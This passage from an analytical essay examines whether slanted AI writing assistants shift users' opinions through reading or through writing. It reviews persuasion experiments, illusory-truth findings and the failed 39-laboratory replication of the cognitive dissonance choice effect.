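Bhat and colleagues compare this to the influence of news organisations. Research on agenda-setting has found that the public comes to see the issues the news covers prominently as important. Bernard Cohen remarked that the press may not succeed in telling people what to think, but is very good at telling them what to think about.

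Those two things are harder to separate for a writing assistant. The researchers had already told participants to write about social media, so the assistant could influence only which aspects they discussed, and many aspects imply an opinion. Few people who write about bullying and loneliness will conclude that social media is good for society. Some topics fit either opinion. Both assistants brought up friends and family, for example, because people can describe social media as helping or harming those relationships.

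The comparison also goes a little beyond the data. Agenda-setting research measures what the public considers important, whereas Bhat and colleagues measured which topics appeared in a single post. Someone may write two sentences about addiction because the assistant mentioned it and still think privacy is the more serious issue.

### Why accepted text rarely contradicts the writer

One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted suggestions about fake news, mental health and harassment because "they weren't wrong". Another noticed during the replay that their post had moved away from their original neutral position, and did not mind. A writer can agree with every sentence in a post and still find the whole more one-sided than their own view. For example, a person who thinks social media does more good than harm can readily accept that it spreads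 false stories, makes some teenagers anxious and makes harassment easier.

So writers seldom accept text that strongly contradicts the view they held beforehand. Jakesch and colleagues likewise found that participants accepted fewer suggestions when the assistant probably disagreed with them. There were exceptions in the interviews. One participant accepted a few unwelcome sentences to see how the assistant worked, while thinking about how to delete them. But writing with an assistant is quite different from the classic experiments on cognitive dissonance, in which people argued for a position they rejected. Any contradiction is usually between the writer's overall view and the overall slant of the post, and it may be too slight to cause much discomfort.

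Writers who report agreeing with a suggestion may mean little more than that they saw nothing wrong with it, so their reports should be read with some caution. In *Think Before You Accept*, Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026) tested how carefully students judge suggestions. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and received eight AI-generated suggestions for revising it. The researchers had deliberately made four of these bad. One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory, with invented references.

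Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones. Those who also had to write down a reason accepted 41%, while they accepted the good ones about as often as the first group (86% and 81%). Having to give a reason should have made little difference to students who had carefully considered the bad suggestions and found them convincing, so many of the acceptances apparently rested on no particular reason. The reasons students wrote were often superficial. The comparison involved only 129 students and concerned the quality of a proposal, not an opinion. Still, it suggests that some of the agreement Bhat and colleagues' participants described was a failure to object.

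### Approving a whole paragraph

People might judge an assistant's text more strictly if they had worked out their own view first. Röttger and colleagues' study gives some idea of whether they would, because its writers had listed at least two reasons and written a paragraph of their own for each proposition before they saw any AI-generated text.

Yet they left most of the AI paragraphs unedited, so this preparation apparently did not make them very demanding. They may have had less to object to than people with a slanted assistant, since the model had received their position and usually wrote in support of it, though more forcefully than they did. Readers of the AI versions found the writers more extreme, more confident, 9.6 points more optimistic and slightly less angry, and rated the text 23.4 points more informative. The three models in the study, Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT, changed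 readers' impressions by similar amounts.

The change was largest for writers whose own paragraphs sounded hesitant. Writers at the 10th percentile of confidence seemed 18.3 points more confident in the AI version, compared with 2.6 points for those at the 90th. Chance probably explains part of this gap. Some paragraphs score low only because of which readers happened to rate them, and another version would tend to score higher anyway. Even so, a person with tentative views is likely to receive a paragraph that sounds considerably more confident than they are.

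The AI paragraphs made readers' impressions of the writers' views less accurate, even though many writers believed the AI had expressed their views better than they could themselves. Röttger and colleagues found this by comparing readers' impressions with the writers' own answers to the same questions.

Writers' approval of these paragraphs also conflicted with what they said they wanted. When asked to rate the acceptability of various changes from 0 to 100, they gave an average of 80.8 to AI making their writing seem clearer but only 35.0 to AI making their political stance seem more extreme. Yet they clearly preferred their own paragraph in only 15.7% of cases. The researchers excluded those cases when measuring the distortion, so the results cover only text that writers considered at least as good as their own.

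A further experiment with 769 writers suggests that they approved because they like forceful prose and tolerate or overlook the more extreme opinion that comes with it. The researchers had the AI produce several versions of each paragraph and used models trained on readers' ratings to select the one whose stance seemed closest to the writer's. This cut the exaggeration from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred the AI version less often, in 48.8% of cases rather than 58.9%. The selected paragraphs also sounded less confident and less clear, which is apparently why writers liked them less.

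An assistant may occasionally introduce a claim that the writer rejects. Abdulhai and colleagues had three language models revise 86 student essays from 2021 about self-driving cars. One student had argued that America was perhaps not ready for these cars because the "perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked only to correct the grammar, a Claude model changed this to "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" but kept the conclusion that America was not ready. The students never saw the revisions, so nobody knows whether they would have caught the mistake. A writer checking only for obvious disagreement might well miss it, since the conclusion still looks right. They would then have put their name to a claim they reject, but they would be unlikely to feel any discomfort about a contradiction they had not noticed.

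## Whether reading the suggestions is enough

Bhat and colleagues found from session logs that people who write with an assistant spend a good part of the session reading. According to the exposure account, this reading is enough to explain why attitudes shift. A slanted assistant shows the writer arguments for one side, repeats the same general point in different words and usually sounds sure of it. All of this could persuade someone who only read the suggestions.

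### How far reading moves people

AI-written arguments persuade people who only read them. Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, had 4,829 Americans rate their support for a policy from 0 to 100, read a message and rate the policy again. Some read an argument by GPT-3 or GPT-3.5 in favor of the policy, and others read something irrelevant, such as a history of skiing. The AI-written arguments raised support for a public smoking ban by 3.6 points, for a ban on assault weapons by 1.8 and for four other policies, including a carbon tax, by an average of 3.2. Arguments by ordinary people were about as persuasive.

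The 2023 writing experiment also used GPT-3, which makes the comparison useful. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of about 30 points, which would be ordinary for such a scale, a shift of 3 points is a d of 0.1, about half of what Jakesch and colleagues found among people who wrote with the assistant. Writing may not explain the difference, because Jakesch and colleagues deliberately avoided topics with entrenched views, whereas Bai and colleagues included some very divisive ones.

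Later research found larger effects. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults either discuss political issues with a language model or only read a 200-word message written by one. A conversation with GPT-4o moved opinions 2.94 points (41%) further than its message did, and one with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) further. The messages alone must therefore have moved opinions by about 7 points (2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 and 3.60 / 0.52 = 6.9). By the same rough conversion, that is a d of about 0.23, slightly more than the whole effect in the 2023 writing experiment.

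Better models may explain part of the gap between the two studies. But *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion*, which compared messages from 24 models among 25,982 US adults, suggests that increasing model size alone yields smaller and smaller gains in persuasiveness. The choice of country and issues may matter as much as the model.

It isn't clear why conversation worked better than a message. The advantage could come from the AI responding to what the person had just typed, much as an inline suggestion does. It could also come from the time spent in conversation (nine minutes on average), the far greater amount of text, or participants contributing their own words. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic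 one.

Information seems to account for much of the persuasion. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, models told to concentrate on facts and evidence had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be persuasive. Across the different strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims, so other differences between the strategies may have contributed. If facts do persuade people, an assistant can supply them to someone who only reads its suggestions.

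A side test in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* is the closest match to the 2023 writing experiment. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that gave either a favourable view of it or a balanced one. Participants typed messages to the chatbot but didn't have to compose an argument. The favourable chatbot moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations relative to the balanced one, close to the 0.22 and 0.19 among people who wrote posts. Three weeks later, a difference of 0.10 remained.

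Hackenburg and colleagues also found that between 36% and 42% of the effect remained a month after conversations with GPT-4o. So if researchers later find that a slanted assistant's influence lasts for weeks, that alone will not show that writing caused it.

People can also be swayed without any AI-written text. Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, let people without strong views use a mock search engine for up to 15 minutes. In their experiment on artificial intelligence, the engine ranked either favourable or critical pages first. The number of people who chose the favoured side rose from 124 to 155 out of 246 (50% to 63%). This was a proportional increase of 25%, compared with 31% in a similar experiment on fracking, which was also a topic in the 2026 writing experiments. Participants wrote nothing, although they chose which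 pages to read.

Some of these shifts could come from people giving answers to please the researcher, as in the writing experiments. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that people who had a persuasive conversation with an AI were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, which is somewhat reassuring. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not the ones that changed behaviour most, so a signature is poor evidence of a changed belief.

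Brief exposure may change beliefs very little. In the eight-week experiment, the covert chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about universal basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants whose earlier chats suggested the most openings for the subject had more than twice as many persuasive conversations as those whose chats suggested the fewest, but they were no more persuaded. A slanted writing assistant is more like the open conversation, because every suggestion is about the topic the person is writing about.

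### Repetition and apparent expertise

Repetition could add to the effect of the arguments themselves. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. They found signs that small studies with weak results were missing from the literature, and after correcting for this they estimated an effect of 0.37, on a scale much like Cohen's d. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and found that the more often people had seen a statement, the truer they rated it.

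The usual explanation is fluency, the ease with which a person takes in a statement. Coherent arguments are easier to follow than incoherent ones, so ease is a reasonable sign of truth. But familiarity also makes a statement easier to take in, and people rarely notice which of the two is responsible. *Repetition increases belief in climate-skeptical claims, even for climate science endorsers* gives this explanation and finds the effect even among people whose views the claims contradict. An inline suggestion may feel especially easy to follow because it continues the reader's own sentence.

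Most of this research concerns facts, but a writing assistant often suggests opinions. Riesthuis and Woods (2023), in *That's just like, your opinion, man*, tested political opinions, such as that the death penalty is one of the best deterrents for violent crime. Participants who had first sorted the statements by topic rated repeated opinions slightly truer than new ones (4.83 compared with 4.71 on a seven-point scale). In a separate experiment, where participants first classified each statement as fact or opinion, the difference almost disappeared (4.18 compared with 4.14).

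In Ye and colleagues' analysis, it also mattered what people were asked to do when they first saw a statement. They suggest that judging its truth early could reduce the later influence of repetition. Writers who ask themselves whether they agree with a suggestion are already judging it, which may protect them somewhat. Repetition therefore probably has only a small added effect on opinions.

A person who accepts a suggested sentence sees it first as a suggestion, then in the text, and perhaps again when checking the finished post. This complicates the comparison between reading and writing. If people who accept suggestions change their views more, the reason may be that they read the suggestions more often.

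The impression of expertise may matter more. In one of Bai and colleagues' experiments, 94% of the people who read an AI-written message thought a human had written it. Even so, they rated its author as better informed and more logical than other participants rated the writers of human-written messages. The text evidently gave this impression without being labeled as AI-written.

Believing that an answer came from an AI can itself make people more likely to adopt it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024), participants judged whether a set of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a partner's answer. When an AI disagreed, participants switched to its answer 33% of the time, but only 17% of the time if they believed the AI was a person. When the answers came from people, participants switched 11%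 of the time, but 32% of the time if told the answers came from an AI. People may defer less to an AI on a political question than on a quick judgement about faces.

### Biases that outlast the advice

If exposure to a biased AI changes how people think, the bias should appear in judgements they make without its help. Glickman and Sharot's participants always answered before seeing the AI's answer, so they couldn't have copied that answer. The AI called about 65% of the sets "more sad", although only half were. Participants called 49.9% of the sets more sad before working with the AI and 56.3% on average while working with it, reaching 61.4% in the last block of trials. Their answers didn't drift this way with human partners.

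Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested whether people keep making an AI's errors after its advice stops. Participants sorted images of invented tissue samples as diseased or healthy according to whether dark or light cells were more common. A simulated AI advised half of them and was always wrong about one kind of sample. After the advice stopped, these participants still misjudged 18% of such samples, compared with 5% among those who had always worked alone. They also tended to extend the error to new samples in which dark and light cells were equally common. A further experiment found the same pattern, although 81% of its participants said they had noticed mistakes in the AI's advice.

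Neither study tests exposure alone, because participants kept answering while they received advice and often gave or switched to the AI's answer. They had therefore practised its mistakes as well as seen them. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, participants only viewed AI-generated portraits of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men. Afterwards, they were more likely to pick a White man when asked who was most likely to hold that job. Viewing abstract patterns had no such effect. This supports the exposure account more directly, though picking a face is very different from holding a considered view on fracking.

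### Reading a list before writing

The first 2026 writing experiment compared reading the AI's arguments before writing an essay with reading them during writing. People who read a static list beforehand shifted less than people who saw suggestions as they wrote, which seems to count against the exposure account. But people with the list could still use its arguments in their essays, and no group read the arguments without writing.

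The two groups also read under different conditions. The list was easier to skim, and people read it several minutes before the survey, while the last suggestion might have appeared seconds before the essay ended. A suggestion also fits the sentence the writer is working on. Someone who has just typed that tests are unfair to poorer pupils may get an answer to that worry, while a list offers everyone the same arguments.

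Any of these differences might make reading more effective, even if the act of writing contributes nothing. Such a gap can be large without anyone writing an essay. In Hackenburg and colleagues' study, conversations were about 50% more persuasive than a static message. The list's weaker effect shows that how people encounter arguments matters, but it is weak evidence that writing matters.

### People who accepted nothing

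The other result from that experiment favours the exposure account. According to Dolan, attitudes shifted even among the roughly 30% of participants with the assistant who accepted none of its words. Even if the researchers analysed these people separately, the comparison could be biased, because participants chose whether to accept anything and those who declined may have had different views from the start.

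An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose an assistant favours standardised testing and 100 people write with it. Half are sceptics, who would answer 2 on the five-point scale if they wrote unaided, and half are supporters, who would answer 4. The control group has the same mix, so its average is 3.0. Thirty of the 100 people accept none of the assistant's suggestions, and researchers compare their average with the control group's.

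| | Mostly sceptics decline | Mostly supporters decline |
|---|---|---|
| People who decline | 24 sceptics, 6 supporters | 6 sceptics, 24 supporters |
| Their average had they written unaided | 2.4 | 3.6 |
| True effect of reading the suggestions | +0.4 | 0 |
| Their average in the survey | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Control group's average | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Apparent effect | −0.2 | +0.6 |

In the first case, reading moved people towards the assistant's view, but the comparison suggests that it pushed them away. In the second, reading had no effect, but the comparison appears to show a large one. The apparent effect is always the true effect plus the difference between the decliners' unaided average and the control group's.

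The first case is probably closer to the truth, because people who disagree with an assistant tend to accept less of its text. But supporters might also decline, for instance because they already have plenty of arguments and enjoy writing. Dolan's account mentions earlier attitude measurements only for the second experiment, so it doesn't show which kind of person declined in the first.

Comparing decliners with people who accepted suggestions is no more reliable. Suppose that, in the first case, reading also raises the answers of the other 70 people by 0.4 and accepting adds nothing. Their average would be about 3.7, compared with 2.8 for the decliners. Accepting suggestions would seem to have moved people by almost a full point, but the whole gap would come from who chose to accept them.

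Measuring attitudes beforehand, as in the second 2026 experiment, accounts for differences in starting views but not for differences in how easily people change their minds. If stubborn people are more likely to decline suggestions, those who decline will shift less than those who accept, even if accepting has no effect.

The eight-week chatbot experiment had a similar problem. The effect was larger among participants whose chats had offered an opening to discuss basic income within a day of the final survey. But whether participants fell into this group depended on their own behaviour, so the researchers caution against treating the estimate as causal.

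The main analysis used a method that avoids selecting people. Being assigned the covert chatbot raised the share of participants who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points, so dividing the overall effect of 0.034 by 0.51 gives roughly 0.07 for people who had such a conversation because of the assignment. This calculation assumes that the assignment affected attitudes only through those conversations. The equivalent in a writing experiment would be to divide the overall shift by the share of people who accepted suggestions. That would assume, contrary to the exposure account, that suggestions have no effect on people who decline them.

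### A control that would separate reading from writing

A better test would randomly assign who can insert suggestions, rather than letting participants choose whether to accept them. Some writers would use the normal editor, and others would use one that shows suggestions at the same moments but doesn't let them insert any. The difference in how far the two groups' beliefs shifted would show how much, if anything, inserting the assistant's words adds to the effect of reading them.

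It is hard to show the same suggestions to writers who can accept them and writers who can only read them, because each suggestion depends on the text so far. If a writer accepts a sentence praising social media, the next suggestion builds on it, while a writer who couldn't accept that sentence would see something else. Researchers could show each read-only writer the exact suggestions from another person's session, but these would often not fit the sentence in progress. Generating new suggestions with the same hidden instructions would keep them relevant, though their content would differ somewhat. Generating new ones seems better, provided that independent judges check that both groups saw equally slanted suggestions.

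Even with Tab disabled, people can still put a suggested idea into their own words, and there are hints of this in Bhat and colleagues' logs. So the experiment would need another group that only watches a recording of someone else's writing session, with the suggestions appearing as they originally did. The replay tool that Bhat and colleagues built for their interviews could play the recordings. If the watchers' views shifted as much as the writers' did, the exposure account would be right.

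A smaller shift among the watchers would be harder to interpret, because people may pay less attention to a stranger's post than to their own. Writers with Tab disabled might also learn to ignore text they can't use. Researchers could check for such differences in attention by testing afterwards how well each group remembers the suggestions. Asking people to evaluate each suggestion as it appears would hold their attention, but Riesthuis and Woods' results suggest the evaluating could itself change the effect.

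The groups would also have to be large. If the whole shift is about 0.2 standard deviations and writing accounts for half of it, the difference between writers and watchers is only 0.1. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group, more people than took part in the entire first experiment of 2026.

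## Cognitive dissonance and the failed replication of the choice effect

Cognitive dissonance, a theory the social psychologist Leon Festinger published in 1957, is the best-known explanation of why writing something might change a person's beliefs more than reading it would. Someone who has told another person that a task they found boring was fun can't take it back, but they can ease the discomfort of the contradiction by deciding that the task wasn't so boring.

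### The dollar experiment

*Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) relates the amount of dissonance to the fraction D / (D + C). D is the combined weight of everything a person knows that conflicts with what they said, and C is the combined weight of everything they know that fits with it. Any reason they had for saying it, such as a reward or a threat, counts toward C.

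Suppose a person's boredom has a weight of 4. A small payment with a weight of 1 gives a dissonance of 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8, and a large payment with a weight of 6 gives 4 / (4 + 6) = 0.4. These invented weights illustrate the prediction that a smaller payment creates more dissonance and so should change the person's mind more. Many psychologists at the time would have expected larger rewards to change people more.

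To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford spend an hour on two very dull tasks. For half an hour they put spools on a tray, emptied it and filled it again. For another half hour they turned 48 pegs, a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of them that his usual helper could not come, and offered them either $1 or $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. The next participant was really a student working for the researchers. A control group received no such request.

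Afterwards, an interviewer asked everyone to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely interesting). The average rating was −0.45 in the control group, −0.05 in the $20 group and +1.35 in the $1 group, so the people paid less to lie rated the tasks most interesting. The reported statistics imply a Cohen's d of about 0.7 between the two paid groups.

To limit demand effects, Festinger and Carlsmith used an interviewer who did not know which group each participant was in and who seemed to be working on a separate survey by the psychology department. However, on the way to the interview, the experimenter told participants in all three groups that most people found the tasks quite interesting. Festinger and Carlsmith included the remark to help anyone who wanted to believe the tasks were interesting. Since every group heard the same remark, it can't explain the difference between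 them by itself, but the $1 group might have changed less without it.

A bigger problem is that the researchers discarded the data of 11 people, 7 from the $1 group and 4 from the $20 group, which left only 20 in each. Five were suspicious about the payment. The others had refused the job, told the woman the truth or, in one case, asked for her phone number to explain things later. People who would not go along with the lie probably still thought the tasks were boring. If all 11 had given the same rating as the average control participant, the gap between the paid groups would shrink from 1.4 points to 1.0.

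### From payment to choice

Later researchers mostly varied participants' sense of choice instead of the payment. In their method, called induced compliance, participants argue for a view they reject, usually in a short essay (called counterattitudinal), and the researchers then measure their attitude. The researchers remind one group that they are free to refuse (high choice) and tell the other group to write (low choice). An order gives the low-choice group a reason for having written the essay, so it adds to C in Festinger's fraction, much as the $20 did. The high-choice group lacks that reason and should change its attitude more.

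Linder, Cooper and Jones established this version in 1967 with two experiments that had 10 or 11 people per group. Researchers also used choice to distinguish dissonance from rival explanations, such as self-perception, and came to see it as a requirement for attitude change. By the 1980s, they had added more requirements. In one influential version of the theory, people change their attitude only if their behaviour has bad consequences that they could have foreseen and feel personally responsible for.

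Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, in *Cognitive Dissonance*, illustrate these conditions with Paul, who loves animals and eats steak. According to the stricter versions of the theory, Paul feels dissonance only if he thinks that he chose to eat meat, that eating it harms animals and that he can't blame someone else for the harm. Researchers later dropped some of these conditions, but choice remained central. In 1996, Harmon-Jones and colleagues reported that people changed their attitude even when their behaviour had no bad consequences.

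Two meta-analyses seemed to confirm that the method works. Kenworthy and colleagues (2011) estimated an effect of d = 0.81, and Kim and colleagues (2014) estimated 0.51, as cited in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024). Even the lower estimate is more than twice the effect that Jakesch and colleagues found for slanted AI suggestions.

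The studies behind such estimates were very small. In 1983, Croyle and Cooper had three groups of 10 students, all opposed to a ban on alcohol at their university, write essays. Two groups argued for the ban, one with high choice and one with low choice, and the third argued against it. The high-choice group changed most, with a d of 2.40. If accurate, this would mean that the average member of that group changed more than about 99% of the people in the comparison groups did, which is hard to believe after writing for only five minutes.

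*When Replication Fails* (Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues, 2024) lists 104 earlier studies that used counterattitudinal essays and varied choice. They averaged about 17 people per condition, and half had fewer than 14. None was preregistered. The 1996 experiments that seemed to show that bad consequences were unnecessary had 10 or 11 people per group, so their evidence is as weak as the evidence that such consequences are needed.

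Small samples can make effects look larger than they are. With 17 people in each of two groups, a difference is statistically significant only if the observed d is about 0.7 or more. If the true effect were 0.43, typical for social psychology, such a study would detect it only a little over one time in five, and would overestimate it whenever it did. If journals mostly published significant results, a meta-analysis of published studies could easily produce an estimate of 0.5 or 0.8 even if the true effect were small or absent.

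### The replication in 39 laboratories

Vaidis and Sleegers organised a much larger test based on Croyle and Cooper's experiment. Researchers in 39 laboratories in 19 countries recruited 4,898 students. The journal accepted the design and the main analyses before anyone collected data.

Most of the students first rated a list of possible university policies in an online survey, on average a little over two weeks before the main session. The policy under study was a rise in tuition fees in all but two laboratories, which used something else, such as classes at 6 a.m. In the main session, students read that a university committee was considering the change and wanted arguments on it. The researchers randomly assigned the students to one of three conditions.

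In the high-choice condition, the experimenter told students that taking part was "completely up to" them, asked whether they were willing and had them sign a form. They then had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs in favour of higher fees. In the low-choice condition, the experimenter told students to begin the same essay without offering a choice. The third group also had a high degree of choice, but wrote a neutral essay suggesting other topics for future committees to look into. Croyle and Cooper's third group had argued for what it already believed, which the new researchers avoided because defending one's own view can strengthen it.

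The high-choice group met the stricter conditions for dissonance fairly well. Its members had agreed to write, had signed their names and believed the committee would use their arguments when deciding whether to raise their fees.

The main analysis covered 3,822 students. The researchers excluded students who had guessed the study's purpose, who would not be at the same university the following year, or whose session had been disturbed. They also excluded one laboratory where 40 students had refused to write the essay.

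| | For higher fees, high choice | For higher fees, low choice | Neutral essay, high choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt free to decline (1–9) | 6.50 | 4.44 | 6.91 |
| Support for the policy beforehand (1–9) | 1.60 | 1.66 | 1.62 |
| Support afterwards (1–9) | 2.60 | 2.66 | 2.14 |
| Change in support | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 |
| Felt uncomfortable (1–5) | 2.13 | 2.16 | 1.87 |
| Felt conflicted (1–5) | 2.61 | 2.66 | 1.89 |

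(The changes come only from students who answered both surveys, so they don't exactly match the differences between the rows above.)

The students who were free to refuse felt freer than those who weren't (d = 0.77), but they didn't support the policy any more afterwards (d = −0.03). The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.04, so the data are hard to reconcile with an effect of even 0.1 in the predicted direction. The results were similar for the change from the first survey to the second (d = 0.02) and for an average of four attitude questions. There was no statistically significant difference in the effects between laboratories.

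Students who had freely argued for higher fees supported them more than students who wrote the neutral essay did (d = 0.26). Their support rose by 1.00 point on the nine-point scale, compared with 0.47 in the neutral group. Since the neutral group had not argued for anything they opposed, roughly half of the 1.00-point rise had nothing to do with arguing for the policy. Most students began near the bottom of the scale, where answers had little room to fall, and reading that a committee was seriously considering higher fees may have made the idea seem less outrageous.

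After writing the essay, the students had become somewhat less opposed to a policy that would cost them money. They still opposed it, with an average score of 2.60, well below the midpoint of 5.

Vaidis and colleagues also checked whether leaving out uncooperative participants, as researchers in this field usually do, would restore the choice effect. About 11% of the high-choice essay group and 6% of the low-choice group refused to write or did not follow the instructions. Leaving them out removes more people from the high-choice group, and probably those with the strongest objections, so it should push the result in the theory's favour. The gap in attitude change between the groups rose only slightly, from 0.03 points to 0.09, and was still not statistically significant.

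The data also help us judge whether asking people for their attitude beforehand, as in the AI experiments, makes them stick to their answer. The essay had about the same effect on students who had not completed the first survey as on those who had, at least when the two surveys were a couple of weeks apart.

### Discomfort without the expected change

According to the theory, discomfort drives the change in attitude. The students who argued for higher fees felt more uncomfortable than the neutral group (d = 0.22) and considerably more conflicted (d = 0.58). The theory also predicts that people given a choice should feel worse, because they can't blame anyone else. But choice made no difference to either feeling, so the prediction failed a second time.

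Among students who had freely argued for higher fees, those who felt more discomfort or conflict supported the policy less afterwards. When the researchers adjusted statistically for feelings of conflict, the gap between this group and the neutral group grew from 0.46 points to 0.63. If conflict had caused the change, adjusting for it should have shrunk the gap.

This doesn't refute the theory. Someone who is still firmly against higher fees has more reason to feel conflicted about having argued for them, while someone who has softened may already have relieved the feeling. The students also rated their feelings after reporting their attitude, so they had to remember how they felt while writing. Vaidis and colleagues point out that dissonance researchers disagree about whether people who feel worse should change their attitudes more, or less, which makes it difficult to say what result would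 have counted against the theory.

The discomfort is also weak evidence against the rival explanations. Vaidis and colleagues argue that it contradicts self-perception theory, which involves no feeling of conflict. But people might dislike writing the essay and also change their attitude for an unrelated reason, such as finding a good argument for higher fees. Ruling that out would require evidence that the discomfort caused the change, which these data don't provide.

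### The dispute over choice

Eddie Harmon-Jones and Cindy Harmon-Jones objected that the low-choice group had too much choice. Its members rated their choice at 4.44 on average, near the middle of the scale. If moderate freedom is enough to cause dissonance, both groups would have experienced it, which would explain why both changed their attitudes. Pauer, Linne and Erb similarly argued that participants today may no longer experience an experimenter's instruction as an order, because consent forms now stress that people can withdraw and everyday life is full of nominal choices, such as accepting cookies on a website.

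Sleegers and colleagues compared how much choice their low-choice group felt with the ratings reported in earlier studies. Their group's rating was indeed higher than most. But nine studies had reported higher ones, and their authors had still interpreted the results as support for the theory. Sleegers and colleagues concede that this part of their design gives some grounds for scepticism.

The objection works only if any freedom above a certain level produces the full dissonance effect, so that two groups above that level would show the same attitudes. If dissonance instead increased gradually with freedom, a clear difference in felt freedom should have produced at least some difference in attitude. Dissonance researchers have never agreed on which is right. An experiment with several levels of choice could test this, but research ethics committees might not allow a condition in which students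 truly feel unable to refuse.

Pauer, Linne and Erb (2024), in *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control*, reanalysed the data using the freedom each student reported instead of the condition they were in. Students who wrote the counterattitudinal essay moved towards its position only if they reported high freedom. This is consistent with the choice effect but doesn't establish it, because the researchers had randomly assigned the instructions, not how free students felt. Strong opposition to higher fees could make a student both feel pushed into writing the essay and less likely to change their mind. Sleegers and colleagues raise this possibility and add that in the neutral group, students who felt freer supported higher fees less, which the theory doesn't explain. The same problem arises with AI users who decline every suggestion, since strong opinions may explain both why they decline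 and why their views don't change.

The two objections are also awkward to combine, because the reanalysis assumes that attitudes change more as felt freedom increases, whereas the first objection depends on a threshold.

Harmon-Jones and Harmon-Jones suggested other reasons for the failure. Students might have blamed their discomfort on the pandemic or on a nervous experimenter, the essays might have been too long, or a short unrelated task at the start might have made the topic seem less important. Sleegers and colleagues replied that people who blamed the pandemic should not have changed their attitudes, yet they did. They added that if a brief task could remove the effect, dissonance would hardly ever occur outside a laboratory, since people are nearly always doing something beforehand. This second reply is fair, and it matters for AI writing, which people often do between other tasks.

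The preprint *Was this Registered Report pilot tested?* raises a more practical concern. Vaidis and colleagues mention no trial run of the full procedure before sending it to 39 laboratories, so a small flaw could have spoiled the results at all of them. They had tested 15 possible essay topics in advance and trained the experimenters with a video, but neither step shows that the whole procedure could produce the classic effect. Still, students did feel the difference in choice, and writing the essay did shift their attitudes, so the procedure can't have failed completely. Some of the laboratories had also found the classic effect in earlier work.

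The argument has since widened to replication in general. "Valid replications require valid methods", published by Harmon-Jones and colleagues in 2025, gives recommendations for laboratory experiments. A Replication Index blog post, *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods—And Originals Don't?*, applies the same demand to the original studies, and argues that psychology journals report more significant results than such studies could plausibly have produced.

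*Influence of Self-Construal and Culture on Cognitive Dissonance* sets out a plan to search the replication data for a choice effect limited to certain people. It predicts stronger effects in individualistic countries and among people who think of themselves as independent of others. Because the overall average was close to zero, a clear effect in some groups would have to be offset by a small, absent, or even reversed effect in others.

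On balance, the evidence against a sizeable choice effect is strong. One experiment with thousands of people and a plan fixed in advance should count for more than a hundred small ones whose researchers had many opportunities to report only what worked. People who feel truly forced might change their views less, but the earlier literature isn't good evidence that they do.

### Is inconsistency enough?

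One way to keep the theory is to drop the requirement of choice and return to Festinger's original idea that inconsistency is what matters. Students in both essay groups wrote something they disagreed with, and both groups' attitudes changed. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says the effect of the essay "tends to support the core hypothesis of cognitive dissonance theory". In a chapter co-written with Vaidis, Buttlar and colleagues are more cautious. They consider dissonance relevant but say the result leaves room for other explanations, including self-persuasion.

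Their caution is justified, because the two kinds of essay differed in more than their consistency with the students' views. Students who argued for higher fees spent several minutes thinking of what fees could pay for, and the neutral group did not. Writing an essay for higher fees might have moved someone with no opinion on the subject just as far, even though they had no view for it to contradict. The replication also had no group that only read arguments for higher fees, so it can't show that writing them was more effective than reading them.

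Going back to Festinger's 1959 version doesn't entirely avoid the problem of choice either, because it also predicts less change in the low-choice group. In that version, any pressure to speak against one's opinion reduces dissonance, and an experimenter's instruction is a form of pressure. A defender could reply that "please begin" is such weak pressure that it reduces dissonance only slightly, but then the earlier studies, many of which used similar instructions, should not have found large effects.

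As in the AI experiments, some of the effect may come only from the students' wish to appear consistent. They took the survey right after writing the essay, so nobody knows whether they felt the same way a week later.

### What this means for accepted AI text

At first sight, people who write with a slanted assistant seem ideal candidates for dissonance. They can reject any suggestion, and Bhat and colleagues' interviewees generally felt in control of their posts. Participants in the 2023 experiment earned $1.50 whatever they wrote, so they could not tell themselves they had taken the assistant's side for money.

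The theory fits less well on the contradiction itself, since writers seldom accept text they clearly disagree with. In Festinger's fraction, D is large for a student who opposes higher fees but argues for them. It is small for a writer who thinks social media does more good than harm and accepts a sentence saying that it makes some teenagers anxious. The writer probably believes the sentence, which adds to C. With invented weights of 1 for D and 4 for C, the fraction is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.2, compared with 0.8 for the $1 lie.

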